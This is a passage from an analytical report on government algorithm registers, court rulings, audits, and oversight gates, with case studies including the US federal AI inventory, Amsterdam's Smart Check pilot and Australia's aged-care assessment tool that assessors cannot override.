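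*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection of AI projects from across Europe. The UK register had 133 records and the European collection had 135 for the UK, but the researchers could match only six. For the Netherlands, they matched nine of the collection's 168 records to a national register of 1,507. Different names and descriptions probably hid some matches, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the registers omitted the rest, but it's a good reason not to assume that the registers or the European collection are complete.

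### Three years of the American inventory

The US inventory is the best place to see what happens to entries over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. The number of entries rose from 710 to 2,133, then to 3,611. The last increase is about 69%, although press reports said that federal uses of AI more than doubled that year.

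The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system, because the 2024 file had no identifiers and agencies often renamed their systems. They compared titles, descriptions and offices, checked the doubtful pairs by hand, and linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. They probably missed some that agencies had renamed or merged.

The questions also changed. The form had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 version added questions about staff training and fail-safes but dropped those about whether a system could act without a human, how the agency looked for disparities between demographic groups, how it told people about the AI and whether they could opt out.

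How an agency classifies a system determines which of the remaining questions it must answer. In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the linked uses as affecting people's rights or safety. The government then merged these classes into "high-impact", which covers the same kinds of effects. In 2025, agencies left 44 of the 272, or about one in six, out of the new class, so they no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those uses.

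Agencies classed 16 of the 44 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They classed the other 28 as not high-impact, which doesn't require a reason, and gave none for 18 of them. Written reasons weren't always informative. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a restatement of the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" class.

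Some of these changes may have been correct. Customs and Border Protection, for example, justified its classification of face matching at airline check-in by noting that travellers can choose not to use it. But agencies also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact in 2025 and the Bureau of Prisons did not.

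Many answers changed between 2024 and 2025 because of how two departments filled in the form. Das and colleagues examined four questions, on development, data, personal information and security approval, that agencies had to answer in both years. The Justice Department, which had left many answers blank in 2024, supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. An overall completion rate would therefore reflect reporting by these two departments more than the state of federal AI.

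Unanswered questions could be a serious loss for an outside reviewer. In 2024, Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, along with medical records. In 2025 it left the questions about data and demographic inputs blank, though nothing in the entry suggests that the score had changed. A reviewer looking for inputs that might disadvantage a group would learn more from the 2024 entry.

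Answers about oversight were often missing too. Agencies reported established training for operators in 18% of the high-impact uses that needed an answer. They left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact systems in use, 94 of them at Veterans Affairs. The department completed most of its risk-management answers after a deadline in April 2026, so many of these blanks reflected late paperwork. It moved its remaining uses into categories that didn't require the answers, but the combined government file showed neither change.

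### Long forms and missing answers

Das and Guha's comparison covers 8,368 records from 72 countries. They grouped the registers' questions into 23 fields. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. But only the Dutch and American registers had a field for risks, and only the American one had a field for appeals.

Those counts probably understate what some governments ask for, because the researchers worked largely from published data files. The UK's full template, for example, has a section on appeals. But it is plausible that registers generally describe technology better than they describe ways to challenge it.

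The American inventory covered 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies completed an average of 55% of the available answers. Argentina's register covered five fields and had no gaps. Comparing completeness alone favors registers with few fields, so a fair comparison needs both the number of fields and the share that agencies complete.

Canada's register has 409 systems, and Das, Tessono and their co-authors found that about 86% are for government employees. The entries describe what the systems can do and how much time they save, but rarely how staff learn to use them or when staff should overrule them. This omission hardly matters for a translation tool, but it matters much more for SSAName3, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. SSAName3 draws on 28 banks of personal information, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers respond to a flag.

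The studies of the American inventory, the Canadian register and Canada's visa system share a lead author and an analytical framework. Researchers using this framework look for human judgement and office routines as well as technology, so they were likely to notice when an entry left these out. The omissions are easy to verify, but other researchers might disagree about how much they matter.

The German marketplace has a field for data-protection impact assessments. Peljto and colleagues found it empty for every system they examined, with no explanation. They had access only to public information, so some of the assessments may exist inside the agencies. They also audited Plattform Lernende Systeme, which lists 1,305 AI projects but no risk assessments. This omission is less damaging because the platform is meant to promote research and innovation rather than to hold public bodies to account.

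### What visa applicants could do with the disclosures

Canada publishes more about its visa triage system than most governments publish about any algorithm. The system sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make the final decision on every application, including all refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares two official documents about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

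One document is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the directive requires. The answers produce a score, which places a system at one of four impact levels. The visa system is at level 2, which covers systems with moderate and reversible effects. Requirements at that level include peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing and a way for people to seek redress.

The other document is a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The reviewers described the model as a decision tree and praised this choice as transparent. They suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. An expert could learn a lot from this exchange.

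An applicant would learn much less from the assessment. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and it gives little detail about what makes an application complex or how its place in the queue affects the wait. The assessment mentions audit trails, a log of changes and a log of overrides, but says many of these aren't public.

The researchers collected 3,227 Reddit posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. About 5% belonged to three groups of posts specifically about temporary visas. In one post, a user described a friend who was refused a transit visa. The refusal letter called the friend's finances insufficient, and the user asked whether the 1,500 Canadian dollars he had reported was not enough for a layover of about four hours.

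The official documents didn't answer that question or explain why the posted processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Applicants trying to understand the increase compared their own waiting times and guessed whether an American visa would speed things up. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their later applications.

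The assessment rates the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the system never refuses anybody. Das and colleagues object that this overlooks the harm of waiting. The system speeds up routine applications, so people with complicated cases may gain little. The concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't measure waiting times for each group. Automation could also free officers to reach the difficult cases sooner.

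The posts are weak evidence about the algorithm. Reddit users don't represent all applicants, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody knows how the system sorted these cases. An officer refused the transit visa, so a better account of the model might not have explained the refusal. The friend needed the officer's grounds and the evidence behind them, which belong in a decision log rather than a register.

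Publishing an exact bank balance could encourage applicants to borrow money until the officer had seen it. But applicants still try to look eligible when the criteria are vague. They exchange advice about what to show, and the researchers worry that this could encourage misrepresentation. People with unusual circumstances also have fewer similar cases to learn from.

### What registers have made possible

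Brauneis and Goodman had to file public-records requests to learn about government algorithms. Anyone can now download thousands of inventory entries and make comparisons that would otherwise take years of requests. For example, an outsider would have struggled to discover that two parts of the Justice Department disagreed about PATTERN without the inventory.

Old editions of the inventory are especially useful. The US Department of Homeland Security used a tool, Hurricane Score, that could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In 2024, the department named bias and false positives as risks, listed country of origin among the demographic inputs and reported a process for contesting outcomes. In 2025, it mentioned only false positives, omitted country of origin and stated that the law ruled out appeals. It gave no reason for these changes. The department retired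 the tool in its update of July 2026. Nothing shows that the inventory caused this, but a journalist or a member of Congress could have used the two entries to ask precise questions.

Registers can also help people investigate a system together. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil-society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices. They studied Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The city's register described Avola's data, the laws it applied, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure.

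The participants used this information and their own experience to map how the city controlled the tool. They identified hazards that the entry alone wouldn't have revealed, including wrongful denials, a gradual decline in performance and people being unable to contest mistakes. The group was small, and some members worked for the city and knew Avola well. Outsiders with only the register might have found much less. The exercise still suggests that an incomplete entry can be useful to people who know what to ask.

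Completing a register entry may improve an agency's work even if nobody reads the entry. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. But oversight bodies and campaign groups told her that the published information was of limited use to them. A government that also wants entries to be useful to outside readers has to design the form for them too.

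### Making old entries useful

Das and colleagues propose several improvements to the American inventory. Each system should have a public identifier that stays the same from year to year. Old answers and retired systems should remain visible, and the government should publish a list of changes to the questions. When an agency moves a system into or out of a high-risk class, it should explain the decision and name the office responsible. Agencies should also state why an answer is missing, since a blank could mean that the answer is late or that the question no longer applies.

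For the housing agency, such an entry might include:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HOUSING-014, the same as last year |
| Class | Not high-impact since 1 March; previously high-impact |
| Reason | Reviewers can no longer suspend payments while they check a claim |
| What changed | How staff use the score, but not the model or the official definition |
| Responsible office and evidence | Benefits review office; new staff instructions and a sample of 200 log entries |
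| Independent review | Not finished; due 1 June |
| Appeals | Question no longer applies because of the new class; last year's answer remains available |

A reader could dispute this reason, because even without suspensions the score still determines which 1,000 households have to produce their bank statements. But the reader would know what to dispute and which office to ask.

Peljto and colleagues describe a German proposal, by Lorenz, that would also record when each change happened and when the agency entered it in the register. Suppose the housing agency switched to version 2 of its model on 1 March but didn't update its entry until 1 June. Someone who received a letter in April could later find out which version had scored her, and that the register was wrong at the time. Peljto and colleagues couldn't tell whether either German platform keeps such a history.

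Das and Guha propose that all registers share a short set of core fields, including an identifier, the responsible organisation, the system's current stage and the date of the last update. Governments could then add sections on topics such as risk and appeals. This would make registers easier to compare without forcing every country to use the same form. Agencies should use one of the added sections to state which recorded outcome the system predicts and how they have checked that outcome against another measure, so that the register covers their goals as well as their technology.

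These repairs take less work than building a register, but agencies would have to keep making them. They also wouldn't reveal a system that an agency never listed. Canada could try them soon, because it plans to replace its first AI register by the end of 2026. If the new entries keep the old identifiers and the first edition stays online, anyone can check what happened to the original 409 systems.

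## Who checks the records and who can stop the system

A journalist who finds a serious fault in a register entry can write about it, but she can't switch the system off. Supporters of documentation argue that good records give courts, auditors and the press evidence to use, and that pressure will follow. Sceptics doubt this. The board adopted the new weights for donor lungs even though the committee that opposed them could cite published forecasts and draw on its own expertise.

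Court cases, audits and two welfare programmes suggest that an outsider with legal power can stop a bad system, but usually only after it has affected people for years. Stopping one before launch is much cheaper, but hardly anyone outside the agency knows enough to object at that point.

### Six gates

An agency decides to use a system several times over, whether or not it notices. It approves the idea, tries the system out, releases it, changes it and eventually stops. A gate is a point where the system can't move on until a named official has read a particular record and signed. The housing agency's gates might look like this:

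| Gate | Record needed | Who signs | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Policy objective, legal basis, alternatives such as a clearer claim form | Head of the agency | A new benefit law or a new use for the score |
| Pilot | Test plan, with pass marks fixed in advance | Head of benefits and an analyst from outside the project | Any change to the label or the pass marks |
| Release | Pilot results for each district, a working decision log, a route of appeal | Head of the agency | A monitoring alarm, or an appeal that reveals a general fault |
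| Re-approval after a change | Old and new versions compared on the same cases | Head of the agency | Results that differ from the forecast |
| Suspension | The alarm or complaint, and how staff will handle cases meanwhile | Head of the review office, acting alone | Evidence that someone has fixed the fault |
| Retirement | Final results, where the logs will be, who is owed a correction | Head of the agency | An appeal or audit about a past decision |

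Suspension should need only one signature, because a mistaken suspension does little harm here. In an average month the agency reviews about 83 households and finds about 33 overpayments. If it suspends a sound model for a month, it can look for most of those overpayments later. If it keeps running a faulty model, at least 50 households a month that owe nothing have to hand over their bank statements. But switching off a system that grants people help may leave them with nothing, so the suspension record has to explain what will replace the system.

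Agencies need to document the retirement of a system because the system's effects outlast the software. After Robodebt ended, the Australian government had to refund people who had paid debts they never owed.

Governments already use parts of this scheme. Canada's directive on automated decisions has required a department's most senior official to approve systems at the third of its four impact levels, and a committee of ministers to approve those at the fourth. Systems at the lower two levels need no special approval. The department itself fills in the questionnaire that sets the level. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive those safeguards in writing. If an agency in the EU has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety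 or rights, Article 26 of the AI Act will require it to suspend the system and tell the vendor and the regulator.

Gates are a weak check if officials sign without reading what they approve. An agency could publish how many systems each official has approved, sent back or refused. A parliamentary committee could use these figures to decide whom to question, though forty approvals and no refusals wouldn't prove that an official had been careless.

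### What four courts ordered

In 2011 Idaho introduced a new formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many recipients' budgets fell sharply. When these recipients asked how the state had calculated their budgets, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal judge made the state disclose the formula.

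More importantly, the state lacked records showing that the formula worked. It had discarded about two-thirds of its historical data because of errors and gaps, then built the formula on what remained. In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process, which protects people from losing benefits arbitrarily. He also faulted the notices and the appeals process, and ordered the state to fix the tool and test it regularly. In a settlement the next year, Idaho agreed to develop a new method and to protect budgets in the meantime.

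Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a similar problem. Their school district rated them partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its equations and code secret. The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores from the information they had. It also wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one score, because that meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's result.

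In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial but didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that people can't check, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

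The Dutch AERIUS case, also from 2017, concerned software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature areas. The government used the results to decide who needed a permit and who got one. Environmental groups couldn't properly contest those decisions without knowing what had gone into the calculation. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such software so that both sides in a dispute can check the figures. Ministers must do this fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

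The ruling required disclosure but didn't stop the nitrogen programme. The same court stopped the programme in 2019 on separate grounds, because it relied on conservation benefits that weren't yet certain.

The fourth case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had rated the customer automatically and wouldn't adequately explain how. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of how their own data led to the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. The EU court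 left a court in Vienna to apply the ruling to the case.

EU data protection law covers public bodies too, so the housing agency can't ignore the judgment. The same court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as the decision itself if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. That ruling could weaken any argument by the agency that a reviewer, not the model, suspends payments.

The two American cases are the best evidence that the power to intervene is useful even without complete records. The judges treated the missing records as a reason to doubt the system, which gives agencies a strong motive to keep them. But the courts intervened late. Idaho's formula had been in use for about five years when the main ruling came, and people had to find lawyers willing to take the case.

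### When the vendor holds the records

The Houston district had agreed to give up much of its ability to check the scores. An official in that position can still sign at the release gate, but her signature provides little assurance because she is relying on the vendor's word.

The agency has to solve this before it buys anything, while the vendor still wants the sale. Amsterdam wrote standard contract clauses for this purpose, and the European Commission later used them as a basis for its own model clauses. Under Amsterdam's clauses, the city can give residents the information needed to explain a decision, while the vendor has to show commercially sensitive details only to auditors who keep them confidential. This is close to the solution the EU court reached in the Austrian case, but it doesn't require a lawsuit. A contract should also let the agency end the contract and keep its logs if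 the vendor refuses an audit.

Contractual rights have no effect unless someone uses them. In December 2024, Australia awarded five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion to organisations that assess older people's care needs, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. An official investigation later found that the health department hadn't enforced the contracts' quality controls or checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which draws on the Guardian's coverage.

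### What auditors found

Public audit offices can examine an algorithm without a legal claim or the vendor's voluntary cooperation. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* tested each system against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and security. Three of the nine met all the requirements. The six that failed included the police's system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police hadn't adequately checked for bias. The auditors didn't choose the nine at random, so the failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

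The court reports to parliament and makes recommendations to ministers, but it can't switch off a system. The government launched its national algorithm register later in 2022, but parliament had already asked for one. When the court surveyed central government again in 2024, it found 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. Only about 5% were in the register, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them.

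The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps. It reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data.

An audit can also make a bad system look respectable. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this "audit-washing" and warn that it is likely when nobody has settled who does the audit, what it covers and what standard applies. The housing agency could hire a firm to check whether the computer had calculated every score correctly. The firm would probably confirm this, and the agency could announce that its model had passed an independent audit, even if the label still counted findings that households had overturned on appeal.

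New York City requires private employers to have their hiring software independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking it. The state comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

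Although hiring software differs from a welfare system, a public agency could also use definitions to avoid an audit. Caputo's proposal that courts defer to audited agencies would give an agency more to gain from doing so. Somebody other than the agency should therefore choose which systems to audit and write the questions. The agency should also have to publish a reply by a fixed date, saying what it will change and which official is responsible.

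### Amsterdam drops its model

Amsterdam is a rare case of a government stopping its own system at the pilot stage. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstruct the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 characteristics that didn't include nationality or gender.

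Tests before the pilot showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted the weights of cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city ran the revised model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

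The city could stop Smart Check because it had a comparison with caseworkers, error figures for each group and an elected official willing to give up a project that had cost roughly half a million euros. If the city had published only its careful design and its bias correction, Smart Check would have looked like a model of responsible practice. Only the pilot record could show that the correction hadn't held up on new applicants.

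Opponents can reasonably say that the approval gate failed. From early on, the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected to scoring applicants. The council had no veto, so the city paid to discover the model didn't work and never had to settle whether it should score applicants at all. Dropping the model also left the choice with caseworkers, who may have biases of their own.

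### The assessment that nobody could override

Australia's aged-care system went through few of these gates. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each older person who wants government-funded help at home and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. The eight levels range from about $10,700 to $78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

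An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can't change it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance promised an override, but the department removed it before launch without consulting providers or consumer advocates. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, traced the ban to page 37 of a user guide, which cited a rule that doesn't mention overriding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Both can be right, because an official may lack the power to do something even if the rule doesn't forbid it.

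A re-approval gate would have exposed a gap in the department's evidence of testing. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They may have shown the questions were workable, but they couldn't show whether the final algorithm gave people the right level when no human could correct it.

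People have made 989 requests for internal review since the tool became mandatory, according to Liao. There were 170 in the whole of 2024–25, under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so applicants won about 59% of those 224 cases. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, 102 had no legal standing, and the published categories do not account for the remaining 65.

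That 59% is not the tool's error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. The number of requests may understate the problem, since many frail people won't appeal. Even so, such a high reversal rate ought to reopen the decision to release the tool. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

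The department's argument is serious. Funding is limited, and if assessors can change results, two people with the same needs may get different amounts depending on who visits them. But a log of overrides would help with this. If one assessor overrode ten times as many results as her colleagues, the department would know to ask her why. If assessors overrode 3% of all results but 40% of those for people with one disease, it would know which part of the algorithm to fix.

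Without an override, the department had to find such faults by other means. In June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. Assessors can still change the answers they enter, so one who is sure that the result is wrong has a reason to exaggerate someone's difficulties until the level looks right. That would corrupt the data that later reviews depend on. No published evidence shows that assessors do this, but letting them override the result openly, with written reasons, would remove the temptation.

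### The override bill and what has happened since

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* lists the bill's three main changes. Assessors could overturn a result they believe understates someone's needs or priority, decision notices would have to be more transparent, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could get a backdated reassessment.

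The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said it would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Letting assessors override the tool could hardly cost billions unless they raised funding for many people, so either they often disagree with the tool or the estimate assumes they would be too generous.

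Rae offered a narrower remedy, in which the official who finalises an assessment could refer a case to the head of the department, who could change the result. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Ombudsman doubts that this kind of referral is enough. Referral moves the decision from someone who has assessed the person to a senior official who has only the file, and it will be slow if many cases are exceptional.

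In August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. *Labor humiliation* (2026), an Australian Greens press release, reproduces the motion in full. The motion doesn't bind the government, and the tool stayed in use.

The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. One of its ten recommendations was a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, as saying that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. An official who doesn't understand a system's legal basis can't properly sign off on it at the approval gate.

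The investigation didn't test how often the algorithm's results were clinically correct, and nobody else has published such a test. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that this information would let outside experts reproduce a result. The government has commissioned an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. The review would be most useful if clinicians assessed a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, because reviews of complaints can't show how the tool treats people who never complain.

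In late November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says they include an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. A year after the tool's launch, an ombudsman and a majority of senators had examined it and asked for this change, but assessors still couldn't override it.

### Australia's planned framework

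The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither the recommendation on explanation and review nor the one on auditing. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the government's move to regulate. Until there is a law, the main new duty is disclosure in privacy policies, which begins on 10 December 2026.

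The framework's definition of automation matters because a law limited to machine learning would miss both the aged-care tool, which ANAO describes as a rules-based algorithm, and Robodebt, which was a simple averaging formula. The monitoring body's powers matter even more. If it can only publish findings, it will be much like the Ombudsman, who can recommend an override but can't order one. Parliament could let it suspend a system for perhaps 60 days, unless a minister publicly overrules it and gives reasons. That would leave the final decision with an elected politician, and the public would know who had made it.
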